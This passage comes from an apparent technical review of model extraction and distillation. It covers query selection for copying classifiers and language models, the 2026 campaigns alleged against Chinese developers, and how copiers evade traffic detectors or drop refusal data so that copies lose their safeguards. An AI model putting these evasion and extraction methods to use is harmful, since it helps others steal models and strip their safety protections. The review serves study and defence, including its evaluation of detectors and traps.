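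Their fix is to pick a prompt at random with some small probability and otherwise follow the selection rule. If the trainer picks prompts one at a time without repeats, the pool shrinks and simple inverse weights are no longer correct. Farquhar and colleagues give the $m$-th of $M$ prompts bought from a pool of $N$ the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule picked that prompt at that step. If every choice is random, all weights are 1. With $N = 10{,}000$, $M = 1{,}000$ and one pick in ten at random, the first prompt gets a weight of 0.1 if it was the top scorer and 9.1 if it was any other. The estimate therefore depends mostly on about 100 random picks and is roughly as precise as a random sample of that size.

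Reweighting is often a bad idea for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that it improved simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks, where the bias towards informative examples can reduce overfitting. The trainer can therefore use the unweighted log for training and the weighted log for measurement. The trainer should also save the student's answer to each prompt before training it on the teacher's answer, because agreement on a prompt the student has trained on is weak evidence of agreement on other prompts.

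### How alike are the two models?

A disagreement rate depends on how the trainer compares answers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability* replaces the comparison with a guessing game. A coin toss secretly decides whether the teacher or the student will answer. An evaluator sends up to $q$ prompts, reads the replies and guesses which model wrote them. The evaluator's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \big|\Pr(\text{correct guess}) - \tfrac12\big|.$$

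The student is $(\epsilon, q, t, \mathbb{A})$-indistinguishable from the teacher if no evaluator in the class $\mathbb{A}$, with at most $q$ queries and computing budget $t$, can tell them apart with an advantage above $\epsilon$. This claim holds only for the stated distribution of prompts.

The study trained a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama student with 1 billion on answers from larger models in the same families. It used 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, in ten categories from coding to safety questions. A classifier built on DistilBERT could tell the Qwen student's answers from the teacher's 77.8% of the time before distillation and 59.8% after. For the Llama student, its accuracy fell from 64.9% to 54.5%. The accuracy of a classifier built on RoBERTa, another small model, fell to 49.9% for the Llama student, so testing only with RoBERTa would have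 made that student look like a perfect imitation.

The classifier's accuracy of 59.8% applies to one answer at a time. If its mistakes were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over 101 answers from the same model would be right about 98% of the time. Any claim that two models are alike therefore has to include the query limit $q$.

The study also gave pairs of answers to a Llama model and asked it which came from the teacher, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. For the Qwen student, the Llama model gave consistent verdicts on 64% of pairs before distillation and 53% after. Of those verdicts, 65.8% were right before distillation and 58.1% after. If the inconsistent verdicts are treated as random guesses, its overall accuracy is 60.2% before and 54.3% after. The distilled student remained easiest to tell from the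 teacher on prompts about style and format, technical questions, coding, and prompts with typos or other noise.

Choosing training prompts by measured disagreement didn't make the Qwen student more similar to its teacher. With 2,000 prompts, the similarity score was 0.8533 for a random sample balanced by category, 0.8515 for the prompts with the most disagreement, and 0.8511 for those with the most disagreement within each category. With 4,000 prompts, every rule selects the whole training pool, yet the scores ranged from 0.8597 to 0.8625. This suggests that differences of about 0.003 are noise, so the experiment found no difference between the rules.

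### Auditing with targeted queries

Selection is much more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. In the earlier pool, 1,000 high-scoring prompts include 400 disagreements, while 1,000 random ones include about 58. A bank that wants to know whether its student model ever drops a legally required warning should search where that seems likely. If it also needs to know how often this happens, it should use known selection probabilities to estimate the rate.

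An outside auditor checking whether a bank's model approves men more often than women has a similar choice. The auditor can reconstruct the model, as in binary search, by querying it where the candidate rules that fit the answers so far disagree, and then measure the copy's approval rates. Or the auditor can sample applicants from each group and compare the model's approval rates directly. Reconstruction typically needs more queries as the model becomes more complex, and it leaves the auditor with a copy that the bank may not want to hand over.

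Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose an audit in which the auditor submits one applicant from each group and the model's owner returns only the difference between the two decisions (1, 0 or −1). The auditor learns a rule that predicts these differences, and queries pairs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree. The average difference gives the gap in approval rates, and its sign shows which group the model favours. Grouping the differences by income or age then shows where the gap is largest.

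They tested this on three public datasets, including one on criminal reoffending and one on credit. After 1,000 queries, the method generally estimated the gap more accurately than sampling or reconstruction, although reconstruction had almost no error when it found the exact model. They also simulated an owner who falsifies answers to hide unfairness. With a linear model on the reoffending data and up to 40% of answers open to manipulation, average error rose from 0.019 to 0.021 for a version of the method that repeats each query on similar pairs, and from 0 to 0.074 for reconstruction.

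The comparisons revealed fewer individual decisions than ordinary queries, but they still revealed some. If the answer is 1, the auditor knows that the model approved the first applicant and refused the second. If it is 0, the auditor knows only that the two decisions were the same. The method also requires the owner to agree to answer in this form, whereas a commercial language model normally returns its full answer to anyone who pays.

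The provider can also learn about the student from the prompts it receives. If questions about balloon payments make up 2% of a bank's customer enquiries but 30% of its teacher calls, the provider can see that the bank is buying many answers on that subject and may guess that its student handles it badly. The selected topics change as the student improves, so the provider's log can also show roughly what the student has learned. If the provider sells a competing product, the bank might not want it to know this, whether or not the provider also searches the log for signs of extraction. Adding random prompts makes the pattern harder to read and helps the bank measure disagreement, but it uses calls that the bank was trying to save.

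## How much does selection help someone copy a model without permission?

Someone who copies a model against its provider's terms can run the same selection loop as a bank with a contract, but their different goals and limits affect how much selection helps.

### What the copier sees, wants and can afford

In the usual threat model, the copier is a customer with black-box access. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, also allows the copier to know public facts, such as the teacher's model family and what the provider sells it for, but not to access the teacher's training data.

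Price and daily limits give both the bank and the copier a reason to send few prompts, but the copier also wants to avoid being noticed by a provider that may be looking for copiers. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) gives both saving money and keeping the attack hidden as reasons to use few queries.

Karmakar and Basu distinguish three aims. The copier may want a student that does the teacher's task equally well, one that matches the teacher's answers on a certain kind of input, or one that matches them on every possible input. The first aim is capability, which is all a company needs if it wants a cheap coding assistant. The other two are forms of fidelity, and they matter to someone who wants to practise attacks on the copy. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) note in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* that a copier can use the copy to design inputs that fool the original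 model. Karmakar and Basu also used their copies to infer whether particular records had been in the teacher's training data.

For a copier who wants capability, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, propose an economic test: copying succeeds if it costs less than building an equally accurate model. Suppose the builder needs $n$ labelled examples, each costing $c$ to collect and $p$ to label, and the copier needs $n_a$ examples at costs $c_a$ and $p_a$. Copying pays if

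$$n_a(c_a+p_a) < n(c+p).$$

Labelling the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 costs an estimated 2,400 dollars, while collecting them is practically free. Copying a model with 20 million generated images, as Truong and colleagues did, therefore saves money only if the teacher charges less than 0.012 cents per answer. If 3,000 suitable photographs are enough, that limit rises to 80 cents, so reducing the number of calls can decide whether copying is worthwhile.

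### Any active learner can be a copier

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, made the link between the two fields precise. In their version of extraction, a server holds a secret rule $f^*$ from a publicly known class of rules. The copier sends up to $q$ inputs of their own choosing, receives $f^*(x)$ for each, and then outputs a copy $\hat f$. The attack succeeds with confidence $\gamma$ if, for every rule the server might hold,

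$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \epsilon\big] \ge \gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{Err}$ measures how far the copy is from the original.

If an active learner that writes its own inputs can learn any rule in the class to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from $q(\epsilon,\delta)$ labels, then a copier can extract any rule in the class with the same guarantee using $q(\epsilon,\delta)$ calls. The copier runs the learner and uses the server's answers as labels. In the earlier loan example, finding the cut-off among 1,000 applications takes ten calls whether or not the person searching has a contract that allows copying.

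Simple models can be extremely cheap to copy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a flat decision boundary over 64 input features with 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at the price Amazon then charged for predictions. With both weight vectors scaled to length 1, the copy was within 0.0001 of the original. An older attack used 1,879 queries and produced a copy 0.665 away, though its designers weren't trying to minimise that distance.

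In the same study, a form of margin selection also reduced the number of queries needed to copy models with curved boundaries (kernel support vector machines). The attacker's program generated random inputs locally and sent the server only the one closest to the current copy's boundary. Compared with an earlier attack that used queries to search for the boundary, this reduced the number of queries on one dataset from 10,901 to 48, and the copy was slightly more accurate. On the other three datasets, the number of queries fell by a factor of 5 to 11, but the copies were about three to four percentage points less accurate.

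Decision trees were much harder to copy. On two of four datasets, active learning took about 250,000 queries, roughly 13 times as many as an older attack that used extra information the server leaked. The formal link between copying and active learning guarantees only that a copier can do as well as an active learner, so a copier who relies on active learning saves no queries on classes of rules where active learning saves none.

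For language models, the result mainly shows that a selection rule works equally well with or without permission. It doesn't help much in estimating how many calls copying would take, because the proof assumes that the learner can represent the secret rule, and a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher does. The learner also writes its own inputs, which is easy when an input is a list of 64 numbers but harder with text, because random strings of words are mostly gibberish. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that for deep networks, even working out how one query narrows down the remaining rules is very complicated.

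### Copying classifiers with public data

Later attacks avoided gibberish by choosing queries from a pool of public data. The best known is ActiveThief, which *ALDEN* (2026) describes as combining unlabelled public data with pool-based active learning. Pal and colleagues published it in 2020. In their first paper on the approach, a year earlier, they copied image classifiers by sending between 10,000 and 30,000 pictures from a public pool of 100,000. The pictures came from ImageNet, a general photograph collection, and the teacher returned only its top label.

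Their best selection rule first picked out images that the student would label differently after a tiny alteration, a sign that they lie near the student's decision boundary. From these it then chose a set on which the student's predictions varied as much as possible. Neither step needed a teacher call. The percentages below show how often the copy agreed with the teacher on the teacher's own kind of images.

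| Teacher's task | Random choice, 30,000 calls | Chosen pictures | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion items | 71.6% | 73.5% with 10,000 calls | At least two thirds |
| Handwritten digits | 97.4% | 97.6% with 15,000 calls | At least half |
| Road signs | 83.8% | 84.3% with 20,000 calls | At least a third |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 76.8% | 78.4% with 30,000 calls | Less than a sixth |

This is good evidence that selection can help someone copy a classifier, but the size of the saving is uncertain. On the fashion items, agreement dropped from 83.2% to 80.8% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 calls, so differences of two points may be noise. The copies also shared the teacher's architecture, which generally gave better results.

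Pal and colleagues' most prominent claim is that their method multiplied agreement on image tasks by 4.7, but they compared it with sending random noise. Most of that improvement came from sending real pictures. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 noise images gave 10.6% agreement, and 10,000 randomly chosen photographs gave 63.8%. Choosing 10,000 photographs by the two-step rule gave 61.5%, slightly worse than random choice.

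*Marich* needed fewer calls, between about 1,000 and 8,500. It passes public data through three filters. The first keeps the inputs likely to be most informative, the second keeps a varied subset, and the third keeps those on which the copy and the teacher differ most. The teacher hasn't answered these inputs yet, so the third filter estimates the difference from earlier answers. The copies reached roughly 60% to 95% of the teacher's accuracy, and their predictions were two to four times closer to the teacher's than those of copies made with existing selection rules. A copy at 60% is poor, since it would be right only 54% of the time if the teacher were 90% accurate.

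Shafran and colleagues found that access to data like the teacher's training data mattered more than any rule for choosing queries. They argue that a copier with even a small amount of such data is mostly using the teacher as a labelling service, and that others are sometimes cheaper. They conclude that the practical threat of copying is "often exaggerated".

That conclusion is less reassuring for language models. A person can label a photograph for a few cents, so using a teacher model instead saves little money. But a lawyer's written answer to a legal question may cost a hundred dollars or more, while a model's may cost a few cents. Suitable prompts are also easy to find or write, because anyone who knows what the students will be used for can guess roughly what users will ask. The copier therefore already benefits from cheap answers to ordinary prompts, and selection only adds to that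 advantage.

### Six attacks on the same language model

The October 2026 benchmark compares six attacks that copy a language model. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and the student was an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each attack could make 1,000 calls to the teacher. Four of them used the same prompts from a pool of 100,000. In that pool, 80% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from eleven collections of test questions.

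The researchers measured capability by averaging accuracy over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They measured fidelity on 3,000 other prompts with BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to compare the wording of two answers. On their scale, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

| Attack | Prompts | What the student learns from | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity |
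|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Fixed pool | Teacher's answers | 61.10 | 0.337 |
| SODA | Fixed pool | Teacher's answers preferred to the student's own | 61.12 | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Pool prompts put into templates | Only the final answers, stripped of other text | 61.05 | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Templates and follow-up questions | Teacher's answers | 59.10 | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Fixed pool | Teacher's answers compared with student attempts | 57.41 | 0.289 |
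| GAD | Fixed pool | Scores from a judge trained alongside the student | 55.80 | 0.148 |

Of the methods compared, only QEDKS builds its prompts from the teacher's answers. It starts with a few questions about a subject, expands them with templates, and then asks follow-up questions about what the teacher wrote. Its student matched the teacher most closely, by a small margin, but was two points less accurate than the plainly trained student. Accuracy and faithfulness differed much more for Model Leeching, whose student was as accurate as any other but produced text nothing like the teacher's, because it was never trained on a complete answer.

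None of the six attacks picks prompts by predicted disagreement, and the researchers turned off a QEDKS feature that schedules queries by perplexity, a measure of how low a probability a model assigns to a text. The benchmark therefore can't show what disagreement-based selection adds. It also gives no score for the student before training, so an accuracy of 61.1% after an attack could be a gain, a loss or no change.

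The results at other budgets suggest that the student learned little from the 1,000 answers. With plain training, accuracy was 60.7% after 100 calls, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The student had already been trained extensively as a chat assistant, so it may have been able to answer most of these questions from the start. Across the same three budgets, accuracy with QEDKS fell from 59.9% to 59.1% to 57.7%. With Model Leeching, it fell from 61.7% at the smallest budget to 56.3% at the largest. Only SODA improved steadily, by a total of 0.6 points.

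After 10,000 calls, the plainly trained student's fidelity had also dropped, from 0.343 to 0.139, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in its answers had risen from 12% to 46%. This looks more like a training problem than a limit on what 10,000 answers can teach, and a copier who noticed it would presumably change the training settings.

The ranking also depends on the models. In a second set of runs, the teacher was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student had 7 billion parameters and had not been trained as a chat assistant. QEDKS reached 63.3% in these runs, and plain training reached 57.6%. A student without chat training has more to learn from the teacher's answers, which might explain why the choice of prompts mattered more. But the benchmark reports no starting score for this student either, and it used one random seed throughout.

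LoRD finished almost four points behind plain training in the benchmark at the same number of calls, which is worse than earlier results suggested. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024) reports that the method reached its best score on a test of everyday physical reasoning with about 87% fewer queries than plain training. The prompts were a random sample, so that saving came from how the student learns from each answer.

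### An experiment that includes the untrained student

*MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) does report the students' scores before the attack. The teacher was GPT-4.1, and the students were three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each attack collected about 500 answers on medicine or cybersecurity, and the students then took three tests in that subject. The table gives the average over all six tests.

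| Student | Before training | EvoKD | QEDKS | MapSteal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 50.8 | 47.9 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| 4 billion | 60.9 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| 9 billion | 63.6 | 63.1 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

QEDKS improved the student in 17 of the 18 combinations of student and test, and MapSteal did so in all 18. So 500 answers are enough to copy some of a commercial model's knowledge, though an improvement of 2 to 4 points doesn't bring a small student close to a leading model.

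EvoKD is the closest method to selection by disagreement. It analyzes the student's predictions and prompts the teacher for new examples that address the student's weaknesses, yet it left the student worse off in 10 of the 18 combinations. Its results also varied a lot from run to run, especially with the smallest student. MapSteal collects answers without examining the student. Each time the teacher answers a question, it also proposes related ones, such as questions about the same illness in pregnant patients, and a schedule divides the budget among the starting topics.

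In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues reworded 179 medical questions that a student model had answered wrongly. The student then got 129 (72%) right. Many of its errors had apparently come from the wording or from luck, so more teaching on those subjects would have been a poor use of teacher calls. A copier who selects queries by disagreement faces the same risk. One remedy would be to reword each prompt locally and call the teacher only if the student still seems likely to fail.

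These results don't show whether selection by disagreement helps someone copy a model. EvoKD writes new prompts instead of ranking a pool, and it trains the student while collecting answers, so its failures may have causes other than selection by disagreement. The main comparison has no group trained on random medical questions, and such a group might have done as well as MapSteal's.

The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.2 on the three medical tests before training, 47.3 after MapSteal with 40 answers and 48.9 after 500, so more than half of the gain came from the first 40 answers. Those answers may have taught the student more about how to approach such questions than about medicine, and almost any 40 answers could do that. Variety did not seem to be the deciding factor, because 31% of the full method's questions were near-duplicates, compared with 8.5% for a simplified version that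 scored 1.2 points lower.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Reports of large-scale copying describe far more calls than any of these experiments. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models in violation of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

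| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |

In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to both accounts, the companies used resellers and other indirect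 routes to hide their identities.

Later figures are larger. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, summarised the allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude and about 49,000 accounts.

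SCSP cautions that these are allegations by the provider and that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the allegations because it sells the model and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it cites the campaigns in its report as a further reason for those limits. The counts may still be right, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic separated a developer's training data from ordinary use through the same resellers.

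The counts also don't measure how much the students learned. SCSP compares the best US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. By November 2025 it had widened to about 9, although the alleged campaigns were continuing. SCSP accepts that Chinese developers made real engineering advances, and that test scores alone can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

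### Volume, targeting or disagreement?

Anthropic's report gives clear evidence that the companies targeted particular skills. It describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The companies also seem to have chosen among teachers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The agencies' profiles list the models each company used and the skills it wanted, from legal writing to software engineering.

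None of this requires measuring disagreement. A developer whose model writes poor code can decide to buy answers about code without scoring any prompts. Sending thousands of variations of one prompt is also roughly the opposite of the batch selection described earlier, which avoids near-duplicates.

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against marking schemes, as a reward model for reinforcement learning. The graded answers in such training normally come from the student, so this resembles the black-box on-policy method of Hong and colleagues and would show the developer where its student was failing. The developer could then choose later prompts that target those failures, but Anthropic doesn't report that DeepSeek did so.

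The provider's records might not reveal whether a copier chose prompts by student–teacher disagreement, because the copier computes the disagreement scores on its own machines and the provider sees only the selected prompts. A shift in topics from week to week could mean that the student had improved or that someone had started a new project. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that copiers sent many prompts and targeted particular skills, but it leaves open whether anyone ranked prompts by disagreement within a skill.

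### Does selection make copying cheaper?

Selection can help someone copy a classifier. In the comparison by Pal and colleagues, it saved between almost none and more than two thirds of the calls. For language models, no experiment described here compares how many calls a copier needs when selecting prompts by disagreement and when sending random ones. The evidence from authorised distillation is mixed, and there is no obvious reason why selection should work better for someone copying without permission.

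Large developers may not care much about the saving. At one cent per answer, the invented price used earlier, 16 million exchanges would cost 160,000 dollars, or 1.6 million if the answers were ten times as long. Halving the number of calls would save between 80,000 and 800,000 dollars across three companies. DeepSeek publicly said that training one of its models cost 5.6 million dollars, a figure the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At one cent each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost 1,500 dollars, so even a perfect selection rule would have made no noticeable difference to DeepSeek's budget.

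Most of the copier's saving comes from having the teacher's answers at all. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost, which is plausible when the alternative is to pay experts or discover the same techniques independently. Selection changes only how many answers the copier buys. It helps most when the copier has little money or few permitted calls, or needs very long answers from the teacher.

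### Does it leave less for the provider to notice?

Fewer calls leave a smaller trace. Anthropic lists massive volume concentrated in a few areas as one sign of a distillation attack. Spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges come to about 670 per account, and a selection rule that halved the calls would reduce this to about 330. The total would still be 8 million exchanges on a few subjects, and Anthropic says it traced the campaigns partly through technical records that don't depend on volume.

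At the other end of the scale, a copier may need so few calls that they can avoid notice without selection. Li and colleagues' student models improved by 2 to 4 points with about 500 answers, fewer calls than many ordinary customers make. Selection would matter most between these extremes, for example if it let someone copy a useful skill with 20,000 calls instead of 200,000. No experiment has shown a reduction of that size for a language model.

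Selected prompts may also be easier to recognise. In the benchmark, two of three detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS prompts but almost none of the batches from the ordinary pool, although both attacks made the same number of calls. QEDKS doesn't select by disagreement, so the result may not apply to methods that do. But a rule that favours unusual or difficult prompts also makes the copier's traffic less like an ordinary customer's, which offsets some of the benefit of sending fewer prompts.

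### Does the copy keep the original's safeguards?

Anthropic warns, without giving measurements, that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The claim is plausible because a student learns from the teacher's refusals only if they are in its training data. Someone who buys a million answers about coding will receive few refusals to questions about pathogens, and can delete those before training. The student may still refuse such questions because of its earlier training, and whoever copies the model can add their own restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write politically acceptable alternatives to sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

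The best related evidence is the study of bounded indistinguishability described earlier, in which the distilled student and its teacher agreed 87.6% of the time on whether to refuse. This is weak evidence about dangerous requests because most of the test prompts were on subjects such as coding and style, where both models would normally answer. Agreement would therefore be high even if the student no longer refused dangerous requests. The October benchmark tests accuracy, wording and repetition, but not refusals of dangerous requests.

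Selecting prompts by disagreement could strengthen or weaken safeguards. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 dangerous requests that the teacher refuses and the student would answer. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include about 10 of them. A rule that predicted disagreement well might include all 100, because a refusal differs so much from a full answer. Training on all the selected examples would then give the student ten times as many refusals as the random sample, which might make it safer. But a copier who wanted an unrestricted model could use the teacher's refusals to identify which examples to remove.

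Some safeguards are separate from the model, so copying the model doesn't copy them, whichever rule selects the queries. A provider can watch for dangerous use, suspend accounts and run separate filters on prompts and answers. A student running on the copier's own machines has none of these safeguards unless the copier installs them, and if the copier publishes the student's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the student without the safeguards.

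## Can a provider detect or blunt selected queries?

A provider can inspect the queries it receives, change its answers, or test a finished model that it suspects of being a copy. Inspecting queries is the most relevant to selection, because choosing prompts by any rule changes the mix of queries the provider receives.

### Comparing traffic with ordinary use

One selected prompt usually looks harmless, so detectors analyze many prompts together. PRADA, published in 2019 to protect image classifiers, measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier one. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do. SEAT, from 2021, checks for too many pairs of very similar queries, such as slightly altered versions of one image.

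In their original forms, neither PRADA nor SEAT works well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest text users and 49.0% of copiers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of copiers, so an alarm from either detector was almost no evidence of copying.

Their own detector turns every query into an embedding and compares a whole window of incoming queries $X$ with a sample of past honest queries $Y$. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

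$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

Here $k$ is a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bars stand for averages over pairs. Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. If the incoming queries also average 0.3, both among themselves and with the honest ones, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If they average 0.5 among themselves and 0.25 with the honest ones, the result is 0.3. The provider can set the alarm level without any examples of attacks, by comparing samples of honest queries with each other and taking the value that 95% of these comparisons stay below.

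Liu and colleagues tested windows of 1,500 queries, using 14 pairings of attack queries with honest ones. The detector flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries, 93.7% of those with one attack query in ten, and 59.0% of those with one in twenty. It flagged only 0.3% of honest windows, well below the 5% one might expect from the threshold, probably because each window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. Large windows are essential when attack queries are mixed with honest ones. In tests on five of the pairings, the detection rate for windows with one attack query in twenty fell from 74.4% with 1,500 queries per window to 1.2% with 100.

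Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% can produce mostly false alarms, because copiers are rare. If a provider checks 10,000 honest windows and 20 from copiers, it gets about 30 false alarms and at most 20 true ones. SEAT, which Liu and colleagues adapted to the same test, had a false-alarm rate of 13.6%, which would produce 1,360 false alarms. The test was also probably easier than real monitoring, because in many pairings the honest queries came from a single collection, such as film reviews or news, and the attack queries came from Wikipedia text. A general-purpose service receives all of these kinds of text from honest customers.

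### Efficient or inconspicuous?

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* reports a harder test, in which detectors were run on batches of 50 queries, with 20 batches for each attack. MMD and SEAT flagged all 20 batches from QEDKS, the method that builds new questions from the teacher's earlier answers. Of the 20 batches drawn from a fixed pool of prompts, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. PRADA also flagged one of the fixed-pool batches, but it flagged none from QEDKS and raised a false alarm on one of four honest batches. MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but with only four honest batches, a detector that flags half of all honest traffic would do the same one time in sixteen.

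A better statistic wouldn't help much to detect prompts from the fixed pool, because most of them came from real conversations with chatbots. If a copier's prompts have the same distribution as ordinary customers' prompts, comparing distributions can't reveal the copier, however large the window.

This suggests a trade-off for the copier between student accuracy and avoiding detection. The QEDKS queries were easier to recognise than ordinary prompts, but with the pair of Qwen models used in these detection tests, they produced a student that was almost six points more accurate. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made the query selection for a film-review classifier less conspicuous. The detection rate when one query in twenty was an attack query fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but the student's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. The detector still flagged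 every window in which at least a tenth of the queries were attack queries.

This trade-off doesn't always hold. With the benchmark's Llama models, QEDKS produced a slightly less accurate student than ordinary prompts did, so a copier in that position would lose no accuracy by sending ordinary prompts. Detection can remove only the advantage gained from selection, which is uncertain for language models. Neither study tested a copier who ranks a pool of ordinary prompts by student uncertainty. The selected prompts would be natural text with an unusual mix of topics, so they would probably be harder to detect than QEDKS prompts and easier to detect than random ones.

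The same is true of an honest customer who uses active learning. A detector that receives only the text can't distinguish the bank whose student is weak on balloon payments from a copier whose student has the same weakness. Specialised customers who train nothing may be flagged wrongly too, since a hospital's questions differ from average traffic. The honest queries in these tests included none from authorised active learners, so the reported false-alarm rates don't cover them.

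A provider could let customers register a distillation project, with its subjects and expected volume, and compare their traffic with the registered plan. Comparing each customer with its own past is riskier, because the past may already contain copying. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of contamination by mixing attack queries into the honest reference sample. When attack queries made up 1% of the sample, the detection rate roughly halved for traffic in which one query in twenty was an attack. At 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

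### Evidence from accounts

Account records can reveal a copier whose prompts look ordinary. Anthropic linked the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and classifiers to detect distillation traffic, including prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning for use as training data. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

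The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for subscriptions with disproportionate use, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because someone copying a model may spread calls so widely that no single company sees the campaign. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

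Neither Anthropic nor the agencies give error rates for these methods, and mistakes seem likely when honest and dishonest users' requests arrive through the same channel. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

### Leading the copier to useless facts

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) present a defence called Knowledge Trap that exploits the copier's rule for selecting queries. It offers a suspected copier facts that are true and sound relevant but don't help with the task, such as the old medical theory of the four humours. A copier who looks for topics the student is uncertain about will tend to ask about these facts.

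The provider prepares decoy topics in advance. A language model proposes obsolete or marginal topics, and a filter removes any that overlap with the vocabulary of the real task. The provider then trains a test model on the rest and keeps only topics that change its score by no more than 0.02. It links each of the 1,500 remaining topics to three others. When a session looks suspicious, the teacher still answers normally but adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics. If the copier asks about it, the teacher answers correctly and mentions the three linked topics. In one run of 200 queries, the provider became suspicious at the fifth query, and about 90% of later queries were about useless topics.

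Dai and Dong also state a lower bound on the average share of later queries that the trap absorbs:

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{F+k}\Big)^{n},$$

where $F$ is the number of topics already on the copier's list, $k$ the number of trap topics added, and $n$ the number of queries left. But this expression is the chance that at least one of $n$ random picks from the list hits the trap, which is a different thing from the average share. With $F = 30$, $k = 3$ and $n = 100$, it is above 99.9%. The share they measured over 500 queries was about 76%, so the measurements are a better guide than the theorem.

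With GPT-4.1 as the teacher and 500 queries, the trap lowered the student's average agreement with the teacher from 44.0% to 37.8% over five tests in medicine, finance and law. On one medical test, agreement fell from 62.3% to 54.1%. Buying more answers didn't make up for the trap in medicine, where 1,000 queries with the trap gave 57.2% agreement, lower than the agreement from 500 queries without it. The main comparison doesn't include an untrained student, so it doesn't show what share of the copier's gain the trap removed.

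None of 8,242 honest queries triggered the trap, but these were test questions, and suspicion also rises with session length. In a separate check on heavy legitimate users, 95% of suspicion scores were at or below 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6. An authorised trainer who selects prompts by uncertainty might cross that threshold and then use part of the query budget on answers based on the four humours.

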